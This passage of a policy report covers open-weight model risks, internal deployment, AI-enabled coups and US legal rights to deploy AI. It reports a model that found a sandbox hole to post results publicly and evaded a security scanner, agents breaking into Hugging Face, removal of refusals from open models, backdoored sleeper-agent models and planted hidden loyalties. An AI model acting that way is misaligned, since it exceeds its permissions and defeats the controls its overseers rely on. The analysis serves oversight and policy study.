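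A lag measured this way shows which older closed model an open one has matched, but it can't predict how long the newest closed model will stay ahead. That limit matters because Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, both from April 2026, showed some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI has seen. America's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found GLM-5.2 well below the strongest closed American models. When AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3 together, it beat GLM-5.2 but trailed the leading American models by a wide margin, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. By October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the gap in cyber ability at six to seven months, with GLM-5.3 as the best open model.

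### What a few months are worth to defenders

How much this lead helps defenders depends on how fast they fix flaws. Suppose a million systems have a flaw that only the closed model can find, and every two months their owners patch half of those still exposed. After t months, the share still exposed is (½)^(t/2). A four-month lead leaves 25% exposed, or 250,000 systems. A seven-month lead leaves about 9%, or 88,000, so the extra three months protect about 162,000 more systems.

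Real patching is messier, because fixes take time to arrive and some owners never install them.

| Lead | Still exposed in the simple case | If the fix takes a month to arrive | If one system in ten never gets it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 25% | 35% | 33% |
| 7 months | 9% | 13% | 18% |

A longer lead helps less and less when some systems never get the fix. After two years, nearly all the exposed systems in the last column would be ones whose owners never apply it, and an attacker with an open model would still find them.

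The head start can also end early, because a published fix shows attackers where the flaw was. Epoch reported in October that GLM-5.3 could turn fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks after Mozilla had published the code but before users received the update. It did this for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. An attacker can do this with a model that understands the fix, even if the model can't find unknown flaws. So defenders may gain more from delivering updates a week sooner than from keeping Mythos exclusive for another month.

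### The case for and against publishing weights

People who run an open model don't depend on its developer. When US export controls led Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026, its customers lost both models at once. A firm running a downloaded copy of GLM-5.2 on its own machines would have been unaffected. The developer also can't raise the firm's price or cancel its access after a change of ownership, as OpenAI proposed to do to Cursor.

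Open weights also help researchers, who can examine and alter a model's internals instead of only sending it questions. Some of AISI's safety research depends on this. Users can keep confidential data on their own computers and adapt the model to a specialised task. Open models also put downward pressure on the prices of closed ones. AISI estimates that a long simulated attack costs about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. Such prices would let a small charity test its own defences, but criminals could use the models at the same prices.

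The main argument against publishing a model is that the developer can't undo it and can no longer filter requests or ban users. The only safeguards left are the refusals trained into the weights, and AISI says that people with the weights can often reverse these easily. Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* describes "abliterated" models, which have had their refusals removed, and notes that many are available on Hugging Face. Defenders of the practice say it helps security researchers study how AI behaves. Catherine Flick, a professor of ethics and games technology, finds this plausible but thinks the harm outweighs the benefit. She points out that removing refusals only lets people use abilities the model already had.

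Some leading open models have almost no safeguards to remove. DeepSeek V4-Pro refused some of AISI's hacking tasks, but the refusals hardly slowed the testers. The Decoder reports that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from helping to write exploits or attack systems. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reaches a similar conclusion about GLM-5.2. A developer that trained its open model to refuse such requests would at least deter users unwilling to put in much effort.

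Researchers have had some success with safeguards that last longer. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, found that small models that had never learned dangerous biology stayed bad at it even after further training on 300 million tokens of text about the subject. But the models could still use such information if it was in the prompt. A determined expert could therefore get around the safeguard, though a novice who didn't know what to supply would get much less help. This approach looks less promising for preventing hacking, because a model needs much of the same knowledge to write secure software.

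### Marginal risk

Most people on both sides think that some models are too dangerous to publish and others are not. They usually judge a release by estimating its marginal risk, which is the harm it would add. Suppose criminals now carry out 30 serious attacks a year with existing models and ordinary tools, and would carry out 36 if Tarn published its model. The marginal risk is the six additional attacks a year.

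If a competitor will publish an equally capable model in four months anyway, Tarn's release adds only two attacks, because it makes a difference for only a third of a year. Researchers and small firms would also have had a similar model in four months, so Tarn can't discount the harm and still count their gains in full.

How much risk an open release seems to add depends largely on which models the developer compares it with. A closed model that refuses most harmful requests is less useful to a criminal than one they can download and run without safeguards. When OpenAI published gpt-oss-120b, the similar capability of open models from DeepSeek and Moonshot was therefore a better argument for the release than its closeness to OpenAI's own closed model. An open model that matches a closed one from five months earlier can still add a good deal of risk if it is the first at that level that anyone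 can run without safeguards.

The baseline for comparison also shifts with each release. If a rule allows any release that adds no more than six attacks, five releases could take the total from 30 to 60 without breaking the rule. Bengio and colleagues warn about this build-up. A government could guard against it by measuring every release from the same starting year or by limiting the total. Either approach would put the fifth developer at a disadvantage, even though its model may be no more harmful than the first developer's.

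Estimating the numbers is harder still, because nobody can observe how many attacks would have happened without a particular model. Developers usually substitute evaluation scores, which measure what a model can do but not how many people would use it that way. The test is still useful, because both sides have to say what they think would happen without the model.

### Whose interests the warnings serve

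Closed developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic have money at stake in this debate, because they sell access to their models and cheap open ones threaten that business. In July 2026 the two rivals were both warning American policymakers about powerful Chinese open models, according to Tom's Hardware, citing Axios. Kristy Loke, who studies Chinese AI governance at King's College London, calls the timing of the companies' calls to slow AI development "very suspicious". Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, fears that governments will let the companies form a "safety cartel".

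Von Thun believes that many of the companies' views on safety are sincere, and Loke attributes the calls to both safety concerns and commercial anxiety. But even sincere beliefs can be convenient for the companies, and people tend to examine beliefs less carefully when they are convenient.

The central warnings don't depend on the companies' word, though. AISI, which sells no models, also concludes that users can remove an open model's safeguards and that nobody can recall the copies. It says just as clearly that open models have real benefits. The companies' motives matter more when they propose a remedy than when they describe a danger. A ban on Chinese models would remove competitors, but it might not prevent many attacks, because criminals could keep using copies they already had. (In the United States, a ban on publishing weights would also raise free speech questions.) Requiring the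 same tests of open and closed models would favour the incumbents less.

Supporters of open models also have interests. Chinese developers gain customers by publishing weights, and companies that sell or rent out chips benefit when more people run their own models.

In September 2026 Nvidia, already the leading seller of AI chips, confirmed that it was buying the model-sharing site Hugging Face for $12.93 billion and promised to leave it open, according to The Next Web's *Nvidia confirms it is buying Hugging Face for $12.93bn* (2026). Copies already downloaded will keep working whatever Nvidia does. But Hugging Face can remove a model or make it harder to find, and Nvidia will control the company that makes those decisions.

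Nvidia has a good commercial reason to keep its promise, since people who download models need chips to run them. But it also has reasons to make exceptions, because it owns stock in Anthropic, which competes with open models, and needs the US government's permission to export its best chips. If officials quietly asked it to take down a Chinese model, it would have more to lose by refusing than Hugging Face did when it was independent. The developer could still post the model on a similar site, such as Alibaba's ModelScope. Skilled users would find it there, but a school or small business that gets all its models from Hugging Face might not look.

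## What are the risks of systems that only their developers can use?

Keeping a model from the public prevents misuse by strangers but not by the developer's own staff, who tend to get the strongest models first. *AI Behind Closed Doors*, published in April 2025 by the research organisation Apollo Research, predicts that AI companies will use their most advanced systems internally first. Staff can use such a model to write software, run experiments and test the company's defences, often with fewer safeguards than apply to the public.

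Many developers' safety policies nevertheless focus on tests before public release. In *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025), METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compares these with crash tests for cars and choking tests for toys. Testing before release suits products that mainly endanger their users, but METR considers it an inadequate framework for AI. Suppose the developer Tarn finishes training a model on 1 February, gives it to its researchers the next day and releases it on 1 June. If the law requires safety tests only before release, Tarn could run them in the last week of May, after nearly four months of internal use.

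### OpenAI's paused model

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes what happened when the company gave some of its staff a model that could work alone for very long periods. Earlier models had usually stopped when they met a restriction, but this one often looked for a way around it. In one case, OpenAI told the model to post its results only on an internal chat service, but the instructions for the public benchmark it was working on were to post them on a website. The model followed the benchmark's instructions, spending an hour finding a hole in its sandbox (the closed-off environment meant to isolate it from outside systems) and then posting the results publicly. In another case, it evaded a security scanner through a series of steps that each looked acceptable.

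OpenAI's existing tests had missed this behaviour, so the company paused the model. It built new tests from the failures, trained the model to remember instructions better over long sessions, and added a monitor that follows a whole session and can interrupt it. When OpenAI replayed a small set of the earlier cases, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions. The company judged the missed actions to be minor and gave staff limited access again. Over the next several weeks, up to 20 July, it saw no serious evasion of the safeguards.

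OpenAI concludes that limited, monitored use is a good way to find problems that tests miss. The episode supports this because a public launch with the same tests would have exposed far more people to the model. But OpenAI alone decided when to pause, how serious the remaining failures were and what to tell the public. That same month, OpenAI agents in an internal test broke into Hugging Face, harming an outside company without any release.

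*It's Time to Regulate the AI Development Process* (MacCarthy and Beier, 2026) argues from the summer's incidents that governments should regulate AI development itself. MacCarthy and Beier cite a report that AI companies are investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which experiments went wrong, although that figure doesn't show how many caused damage. They doubt that companies racing each other will solve the problem alone, and they want policymakers to oversee the writing of scientific protocols for AI research. *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI* (Toh, 2026), written for the Brennan Center for Justice, an American law and policy institute, makes a similar case. Toh wants safeguards to cover "risky uses of advanced models behind closed doors" as well as public releases.

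Such rules could slow safety research, because much of it also happens inside these companies and needs the same models. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*, OpenAI halted a significant number of tasks until it could move them to better-protected systems, and it moved safety work first. A regulator that required a permit for every risky experiment could delay the work that makes later experiments safer. Still, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* acknowledges that models pose risks before release, when they are developed and tested internally, and that these risks grow as the models become more capable.

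### Two dangers of internal use

*AI Behind Closed Doors* calls the governance of internal systems a "critical blind spot" and describes two main dangers. In the first, a company uses AI to speed up its own AI research, and a system with aims its developers didn't intend uses its role in that research to influence its successors. Progress might be so fast that people outside the company learn of it too late. The second danger is a concentration of power in the company.

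OpenAI's paused model gives some support to the first concern, because it shows that a model inside a company can evade controls its developer thought adequate. But that model was trying to complete the tasks people had given it. The incidents don't show a system with long-term plans of its own, which Apollo Research's more serious scenario requires.

### How a small group could use AI to seize power

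*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) examines an extreme form of the second danger. Its argument starts from the fact that anyone who wants to seize power illegally has so far needed many people to cooperate. In December 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law and sent soldiers to parliament. Legislators got in anyway and voted the decree down within three hours. The country's Constitutional Court later partly credited soldiers and police who carried out their orders half-heartedly.

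Suppose a plot needs n people, and each has an independent chance r of refusing or exposing it. The chance that nobody does is (1 − r)^n. If r is 1%, that chance is less than 1% for a plot that needs 500 people and about 95% for a plot that needs five. (Real people don't decide independently, since one officer's refusal or obedience may encourage others to do the same.) If AI systems could do the work of the other 495, the plot would no longer need most of the people who might have stopped it.

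Davidson and colleagues describe three ways this could happen:

- **Systems loyal to a leader.** A head of government or a general replaces soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only that person. The loyalty may be quite open.
- **Hidden loyalties.** A few people at a developer train a model to serve them secretly. It passes its safety tests, an army or government installs it, and it later acts for the people who trained it.
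- **Exclusive access.** A few people at a developer or in government are the only ones who can use systems that surpass humans at hacking, persuasion, strategy and weapons design. They use these systems to gain power until they can take over.

All three depend on AI becoming able to do most of the work of the people it replaces, which today's systems can't. The systems would also have to do what the plotters want, and other people would have to fail to respond in time.

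### Testing the argument

The second route requires someone to plant a loyalty that testers don't find. In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger and colleagues (2024) trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. This shows only that the first step is possible, because a model that reacts to a date is much simpler than one that serves a person for years in situations nobody foresaw.

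Auditors can also find such behaviour. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues trained a model with a concealed aim and asked four teams to discover it. Three succeeded. The fourth, which could only send the model requests and had no access to its weights or training data, failed. An army that bought AI systems as a service would have much the same limited access as the fourth team.

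For a company, the weakest premise is probably that exclusive access would give it enough of a lead. Suppose Tarn's internal model is three months ahead of its public one, which is four months ahead of the best open-weight model. Tarn's insiders are then seven months ahead of anyone who doesn't need Tarn's permission. At the present pace of AI progress, that lead might make them better hackers than everyone else, but it wouldn't give them control of a country. If AI progressed ten times faster, a seven-month lead would equal nearly six years of progress at today's rate. That would be a huge advantage, unless rivals used their own AI to catch up sooner.

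A company would also have to turn its lead into physical control. It could use AI to design a new weapon but would need factories to build it, and the government could cut off the electricity to its data centres. Hacking and persuasion need no factories, so these obstacles don't rule out the third route. But they make the first look more plausible, because a head of state already commands an army and doesn't need to be ahead of anyone. The first route does require an army that has handed most of its work to machines.

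One objection is that almost everyone, including most powerful people, would lose from such a takeover and so would join forces to prevent it. This would be a strong protection if they recognised the danger early. But replacing clerks with AI looks like saving money, and putting drones under central command looks like ordinary military reform. By the time the combined effect was clear, the officials who might have refused an order could already have been replaced. Courts and legislatures also need weeks or months to act, and AI could shorten the time they have.

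Another objection is that a leader who relied on AI to seize power might lose control to it. He couldn't easily ask people to supervise the AI, because most people would oppose what he was doing. A careful person would see this risk and refrain, but someone who attempts a coup may not be careful. The risk therefore makes a human takeover less likely to succeed, but doesn't make the attempt much safer for everyone else.

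Davidson doesn't think anyone at the leading companies is explicitly planning such a coup today, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *What if Humans Weaponize Superintelligence*. This makes the argument harder to test, but it also makes checks easier to introduce, since a company can accept them now without admitting that anyone there is under suspicion.

### Which rules apply to internal use

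California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, imposes duties that explicitly cover internal use. The main trigger for duties under the EU's AI Act is a model's entry to the market, and a voluntary code of practice explains how developers can comply.

| Rule | What it requires | Where it stops |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Large developers publish how they manage catastrophic risks from internal use, and regularly send the state summaries of their assessments | Nobody has to approve the use; smaller developers have fewer duties |
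| AI Act | Providers of the most capable models assess and reduce serious risks, including those from development, and protect the model | These duties mainly cover models on the EU market; research and testing before that are largely exempt |
| Code of practice | Signatories assess risks throughout a model's life and guard against theft by insiders | Signing is voluntary; the main report to regulators comes around the time of market release |

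SB 53 counts a developer as large if its annual revenue exceeds $500 million. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. Developers must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, but most of the incident types the law lists involve death, injury or an actual catastrophe.

Because OpenAI's paused model hurt nobody, it would have qualified only under a separate category, for models that use deceptive techniques to subvert their developer's controls in a way that shows materially higher catastrophic risk. The model hid its actions from a scanner but told its user that it was getting around the scanner. Lawyers could dispute whether that was deceptive. Mackenzie Arnold, who directs American policy at LawAI, a legal research institute, says that voluntary reports from AI companies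 have proved insufficient and calls for mandatory incident reporting backed by the ability to investigate.

Under the AI Act, a developer's duties for an internal model depend largely on whether the model is also on sale. Tarn's research tool and public app use the same model, so if Tarn sells the app in Europe, the Act's duties probably cover that model. If Tarn kept its next model entirely in-house, those duties might not apply. A recital to the Act (an introductory passage that guides its interpretation) excludes models that a company uses only for internal processes, if these aren't essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights. Research on the next model might well fit that description, but *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* concluded that the question is still open.

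Kwon and Casper also point out that a single assessment soon goes out of date when a company keeps changing its internal system. Tarn might assess its research tool in March, connect it to the company's payment system in April and let it start training runs in May. A quarterly summary would reach California after the riskiest change had happened.

### Checks on the people inside

The simplest check is to require several people to approve sensitive uses, such as running a powerful model without safeguards or changing whose instructions it follows. If each of three approvers has an independent 5% chance of going along with an abuse, all three will do so once in 8,000 attempts. But if there is also a 2% chance that the chief executive pressures all of them into agreeing, the abuse would get through about once in 50. Adding a fourth approver would hardly help. At least one approver should therefore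 be someone the chief executive can't dismiss.

A log of who used which model, and for what, makes abuse harder to hide, but only if the people and systems it records can't edit it. According to Help Net Security, OpenAI is improving how it collects and monitors security logs. The company has also reduced standing privileges, which are permissions that people or programs hold all the time instead of for one task.

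Someone also has to read the logs. If Tarn's internal AI systems take 10 million actions a day and a monitor flags one in a thousand, people have 10,000 cases to check each day. At five minutes per case, that would take about 104 full-time reviewers. Tarn would probably use AI to do most of the checking, and if that system had a hidden loyalty, it could conceal abuses by the others. Using a monitor from a different developer would reduce this risk, although Tarn might not want to give a competitor's product access to its research.

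Embedded evaluators are outside experts who work inside a company and examine its systems before and after release. Dario Amodei proposed them in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) and committed Anthropic to having them. Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same, according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026). These evaluators could have told outsiders whether the failures that OpenAI's new safeguards missed were really minor.

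How much outside evaluators achieve depends on their access and independence. The auditing experiment suggests they need a model's weights and training data, and they also need to know that a secret model exists. A company that admits evaluators voluntarily can restrict what they see or end the arrangement when they find something embarrassing. American nuclear regulators station their own inspectors at power plants, and the owners can't remove them. AI evaluators would be much more useful if the law guaranteed their access and let them report serious findings to a regulator without the company's consent.

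Whistleblowers can reveal what a company hides from its evaluators. SB 53 protects employees whose job involves assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents, and it requires large developers to give them an anonymous way to report concerns internally. An engineer who works on chips and notices a suspicious training run may not qualify. California's general employment law protects people who report suspected violations of the law, but secretly training a model to favour the chief executive might not violate any specific law. Whistleblowing also becomes less reliable as AI takes over more of the research, because fewer people see what the company is doing.

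A developer could also train its models to refuse illegal orders, whoever gives them. AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025), a podcast interview, discusses the downsides of AI systems that are loyal to the law. One problem is that a leader with an obedient legislature can change the law first. A system that refused only clearly unconstitutional orders would still be better than one that obeyed a single person.

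### Sharing capabilities sooner

All these checks leave the strongest systems with a few people and try to supervise those people. Davidson and colleagues also want developers to share their capabilities with several independent groups, so that none has a large advantage. Mint's opinion piece *America should not imprison frontier AI* makes a related argument against long restrictions. If regulators held back several generations of models, the few people with access would gain great power, and everyone else would face a sudden jump in capability when the models came out. The piece favours a period of evaluation followed by a staggered release to trusted institutions.

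Sharing brings back the risks of misuse and leaks, which a developer can limit by keeping the weights and providing access as a service. But if Tarn gave the national parliament access to its best model this way, it could cut off that access during a crisis. The parliament would be better protected if it could use models from several suppliers, or run one on its own machines. Giving access only to the executive branch could make matters worse, because the leader in the first route might be the one who receives it.

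Leicht, in *Locked Down*, expects governments to tighten their control over AI on security grounds, and argues that some security measures should distribute power instead of concentrating it. Tools for defending computer networks are a good candidate, because a court, a newspaper and an opposition party can all use them for protection without gaining much ability to attack anyone. Sharing research methods with rival developers would shrink the leader's advantage, but it is riskier, because in the model by Armstrong and colleagues, developers often take fewer safety precautions when they can see that a competitor is close.

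## Is there a legal right to deploy an AI system?

American developers are free to publish or sell most AI models because no law forbids it, but a government could end that freedom by passing a law against it. A legal right would also protect them by limiting what the government may forbid. The jurist Wesley Hohfeld called the freedom a privilege and the protection an immunity. Suppose a company called Tarn publishes a model's weights in March, when it needs only a privilege, and in April Congress bans anyone from publishing such models. Tarn would then need an immunity to publish another one in May.

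No American court seems to have recognised a right to deploy AI as such. Developers therefore rely on older rights to free speech, property and fair procedure, and legislators in several states have tried to add a "right to compute".

### Montana's right to compute

Montana passed the first right-to-compute law in April 2025. Under the Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (2025), state and local governments may restrict people's ability to own or use "computational resources" for lawful purposes only if the restriction is "demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to fulfill a compelling government interest".

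The act defines computational resources to include chips, software and machine learning, and it counts permits and tests as restrictions. Suppose a Montana county feared cyberattacks and required a permit to run any model above a certain size. The county would have to show that it couldn't protect the public in a less restrictive way, such as by prosecuting the attackers.

The act counts several government interests as compelling, including ensuring that critical infrastructure controlled by an AI system has a risk management policy, countering fraud and deception, protecting people from those who knowingly distribute harmful deepfakes, and preventing data centres from causing a nuisance. The list is open-ended, so Montana could argue that preventing cyberattacks belongs on it. The act also does not change intellectual property law. The enacted version does not require a shutdown mechanism,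 although *Right to compute moves forward in other states*, an article from the Mackinac Center, a free-market think tank, describes one as required.

The act protects owning and using computational resources, but publishing a file for others to use may not count as either. It also covers only lawful purposes. If Montana made it a crime to publish certain weights, the state could argue that publishing them was no longer lawful and so not protected. A court would probably reject this argument because it would exempt every ban from the act's test, but no court seems to have applied the act yet. A later legislature can also repeal the act or add an exception.

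The act can't bind federal authorities either. The US Constitution makes valid federal law supreme over state law, and the act defines "government entity" to mean only state and local bodies. Customers in Montana therefore had no claim under the act when federal export controls led Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026.

Other states have been slower. The New Hampshire General Court's *relative to the right to compute* (2026) passed the House in March 2026, but the Senate sent it for further study in May. An Ohio House committee approved a bill in June, according to FastDemocracy's *Enact the Ohio Right to Compute Act* (2025), but the full House had not passed it by August. South Carolina's bill was still in committee in March. Some New Hampshire legislators also want to amend the state constitution so that people can "freely access, use, and employ computation resources",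 a phrase quoted in testimony by R Street, a think tank that supports these laws. An amendment would bind later legislatures in New Hampshire, but not Congress.

Supporters say that these laws rightly place the burden of proof on the government to justify a restriction, rather than on people to justify using a computer. That seems reasonable for a spreadsheet, but less clearly so for a model whose developer understands its dangers far better than the state does. In that case, the state may need a compulsory test to get the evidence required to justify a restriction.

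### How courts test a limit on speech

A developer who wants to challenge a federal ban will probably turn first to the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech. A court first asks whether the amendment covers the banned activity. If it does, the court decides how strong the government's reasons must be, a standard American lawyers call the level of scrutiny.

| Level | When it usually applies | What the government must show |
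|---|---|---|
| Rational basis | The law restricts no protected speech or other fundamental right | A reasonable link to a legitimate aim |
| Intermediate scrutiny | The law burdens speech for reasons unrelated to its content, or restricts commercial speech | An important aim, and no much greater burden on speech than the aim needs |
| Strict scrutiny | The law targets speech because of its subject or viewpoint | A compelling aim, and no less restrictive way to achieve it |

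Most laws survive rational-basis review, few survive strict scrutiny, and either side may win under intermediate scrutiny, so the outcome of a lawsuit can depend almost entirely on which level of review the judge chooses.

### Source code

Programmers write source code in a language that people can read, and a computer translates it into object code, which is meant for machines. In the 1990s the US government controlled exports of encryption software, and the mathematician Daniel Bernstein needed a licence to publish the source code of his encryption program. In *Bernstein v. United States Department of Justice* (1999), a divided federal appeals court ruled for him. The majority found that cryptographers used source code to state ideas precisely and check each other's work. It did not rule on object code. The court later withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, so *Bernstein* is not a binding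 precedent.

In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), another professor wanted to post encryption code on his website, and a different appeals court went further, holding that the First Amendment protects source code in general. It compared code to a musical score, which most people can't read but musicians use to communicate. Because code also makes machines do things, the court chose intermediate scrutiny. It sent the case back to the lower court without deciding whether the export rules were constitutional.

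In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), a website publisher posted a program that unlocked copy-protected DVDs. The appeals court treated the program's source code and object code as speech but still upheld the law against distributing such programs. The law targeted the program's ability to unlock a disc, regardless of the ideas the code expressed. An AI developer may therefore lose even if it persuades a court that its model file is speech.

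Judge Krause's opinion in *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey* (2026) has made it harder to bring code under the First Amendment. Defense Distributed, a Texas company, publishes files for making guns on a 3D printer, and New Jersey had made it a crime to send such files to residents without a manufacturer's licence. Writing for a unanimous appeals court, Krause held that the First Amendment can cover code, but not purely functional code with no expressive purpose or use. She noted that robbing a bank isn't speech, even though it would teach onlookers how to rob one. She also rejected the comparison between code and music, because a written score can't make anything happen by itself.

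The ruling in Defense Distributed's case requires courts to consider the type of code, how people use it, who is communicating with whom, what the code is for and any ideas it conveys. Defense Distributed lost because its complaint didn't explain these things and it turned down a chance to add them. The court did not decide whether files for printing a gun are speech.

Defense Distributed (2026) has asked the Supreme Court whether the First Amendment covers code that communicates something "without more". *SCOTUS Directs New Jersey AG to Respond in 'Code Is Speech' Case* (Edwards, 2026) reports that the justices told New Jersey in September to respond to the petition. Asking for a response shows some interest in the case but doesn't mean the justices will hear it.

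For AI developers, these cases are most useful for protecting training code, which programmers read, discuss and improve. Tarn would have a good claim that the First Amendment covers its training code, and an even better one for a research paper explaining its methods.

### Weights

The cases that treat code as speech apply poorly to model weights. Nobody can read billions of numbers the way cryptographers read Bernstein's program, and most people download weights to run the model. Because an automated training process sets the numbers, Tarn would also struggle to tell a judge what idea it had expressed in any given matrix.

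Krause draws on an older case that distinguished a book about mushrooms from an aeronautical chart. The book conveys thoughts, whereas a pilot uses the chart as a tool, like a compass. Model weights look more like the chart. The chart may contain more accurate information than the book, but that doesn't make it protected speech.

There are also arguments for a right to publish a model's weights. Researchers study weights to find out how a model works, and someone who claims to have trained a model without dangerous knowledge may need to publish the weights so that others can check. This resembles the peer review that impressed the judges in *Bernstein*. A university laboratory that posts a model alongside a paper about its inner workings has a better claim to that right than a company that posts one to attract customers. But a criminal could use either model, so a law that exempts research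 could easily fail to keep dangerous weights private.

Developers can also argue that a model is a tool for making speech. In 1983 the Supreme Court struck down a Minnesota tax on paper and ink that fell mainly on a few large newspapers. A government that burdens paper and ink can burden what people write, even though the materials aren't speech. On this view, a ban on model weights would affect novelists and campaigners who use AI to write. The comparison is weaker if they can still use the same model through a website.

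### Outputs

A model's answers might seem easier to protect as speech, since they are made of words. *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) concerned laws in Texas and Florida that limited how large online platforms could remove or rank users' posts. The Supreme Court said a platform engages in expression when it selects and orders other people's posts under its own standards. It left open how to treat feeds that respond only to users' behaviour, and returned both cases to the lower courts because they hadn't considered everything the laws applied to. In a separate opinion, Justice Amy Coney Barrett wondered whether the same protection would apply if a platform let an AI decide what counted as hateful.

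*Moody* helps Tarn most where people at Tarn have made a choice about what its model says. If Tarn trains the model to decline to endorse political candidates, it has an editorial policy much like a newspaper's. It is less clear who is speaking when a user asks for a bedtime story about a badger and gets one that nobody at Tarn wrote or foresaw.

Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies in federal court in Florida after her 14-year-old son, who had become attached to one of the company's chatbots, killed himself. The company argued that the First Amendment protected the chatbot's words. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), the judge was not prepared to hold at that stage that the words were speech, because the company hadn't explained why words strung together by a language model should count. She did let the company assert its users' right to receive speech. The parties agreed to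 settle in January 2026, so no higher court reviewed the ruling.

The users' right to receive information may be the better argument. Readers can have an interest in receiving information even if its source has no rights, so a court could protect that interest without deciding whether a model can speak. That protection would have limits. Krause writes that laws against distributing destructive viruses or ransomware don't automatically violate the First Amendment, and such programs are just as destructive when an AI writes them.

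In April 2026, xAI sued Colorado over a law against discrimination by AI systems, seeking a ruling on whether free speech protections cover AI outputs. Bloomberg Law's *Elon Musk's xAI Sues Colorado Over AI Anti-Discrimination Law* (2026) quotes the company's claim that the law would make developers "embed the state's preferred views into the very fabric of AI systems". If a judge agreed, strict scrutiny would probably apply. The Justice Department joined the suit but based its argument on equal protection instead of free speech. Colorado replaced the law in May, before it took effect, and the litigation was still pending in August, according to Mondaq's *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law*.

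### Running a service

A company that sells access to a model is running a business, and governments routinely regulate businesses without raising free speech questions. Those questions arise when a rule controls what the company must say or when shutting down the service would silence its users.

A California law requires developers of publicly available generative AI to post a summary of their training data. xAI challenged the law, arguing that it compelled the company to speak. In March 2026 a federal judge applied the intermediate test for commercial speech, which requires a law to directly advance a substantial interest and be no more extensive than necessary, according to his order as quoted on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy (2026). Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) reports that he declined to block the law while the case continued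 and complained of xAI's "generalizations and hypotheticals about the AI model development industry". Loring (2026) stresses that he found only that xAI hadn't shown it was likely to win. xAI has appealed.

The closest ruling to a ban on deploying an AI system is *TikTok v. Garland* (2025). Congress had forbidden app stores and hosting companies to distribute or maintain TikTok in the United States unless ByteDance, its Chinese parent company, gave up control. The government's main concern was that the app collected data on about 170 million American users, which Chinese law could force ByteDance to hand over. The Supreme Court assumed, without deciding, that the First Amendment applied, and it chose intermediate scrutiny because this concern was unrelated to what people said on TikTok. The justices unanimously upheld the law but stressed that the ruling was narrow.

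This would help the government defend a ban on a chatbot that a Chinese company runs from its own servers, since users type confidential things into chatbots. It would help much less with a ban on Chinese weights, because a hospital that runs GLM-5.2 on its own machines sends Z.AI nothing. The government would need evidence of another danger, such as hidden flaws in the model or the hacking it makes possible. Congress had also given ByteDance the option of selling TikTok, but selling an AI developer wouldn't change who trained its model.

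### Property and trade secrets

Under the Fifth Amendment, the government must pay fair compensation when it takes private property for public use. If officials seized Tarn's only copy of its weights for an army project, Tarn would have a strong claim to compensation. If the government instead banned Tarn from selling or publishing the weights, Tarn would still have the file, so courts would weigh how much money it lost, what it could reasonably have expected when it invested, and what kind of action the government took.

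Owners usually lose such cases. In *Andrus v. Allard* (1979), the Supreme Court held that Congress had not taken traders' property by forbidding them to sell eagle feathers they owned, even though selling the feathers was their most profitable use. When the Court later required compensation for a rule that made a piece of land worthless, it said that owners of personal property should expect that new regulation might make their property worthless. A developer of dangerous software would find it hard to argue that regulation was unexpected.

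Governments may also want a developer to disclose information before it sells a model. The leading case is *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), about health and safety data that the pesticide maker Monsanto had given the government to get its products registered. The Supreme Court held that trade secrets can be property. It found no taking of data that Monsanto submitted after a 1978 law made clear what the government could disclose, because the company had accepted those terms in exchange for permission to sell. But the law had promised confidentiality for data submitted between 1972 and 1978, and breaking that promise could be a taking.

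Suppose a law requires Tarn to give safety test results to a regulator that may publish them. On *Monsanto*'s reasoning, the government can set this condition for models Tarn sells from now on. But if the regulator promised in 2026 to keep that year's results secret, then published them in 2028, the government might owe Tarn compensation.

Courts have limited the reach of *Monsanto*. In 2015 the Supreme Court refused to apply it to raisin growers who had to hand over part of their crop, noting that raisins are not a hazardous pesticide. An appeals court had earlier blocked a Massachusetts law that let the state publish the ingredients of cigarettes. Although cigarettes are hazardous, the court ruled against the law because the companies would have lost valuable secrets. A law that made Tarn publish its weights as a condition of selling access would destroy the secret, and a court might well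 require compensation.

xAI also argued that California's training-data law took its trade secrets. The judge found the claim unlikely to succeed "based on the Complaint as pled", as Chambers' *Trade Secrets 2026* (2026) quotes him. According to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law*, xAI hadn't identified its secrets precisely enough. A developer with a better complaint could still win, though it faces an awkward choice between describing its secrets to a court and having no case.

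### Fair procedure and secret reasons

The Constitution also forbids the government to deprive anyone of liberty or property without due process of law. This requirement mostly controls how the government decides. A company normally gets notice, a chance to respond and an unbiased decision-maker, although in an emergency officials can act first and hold the hearing afterwards.

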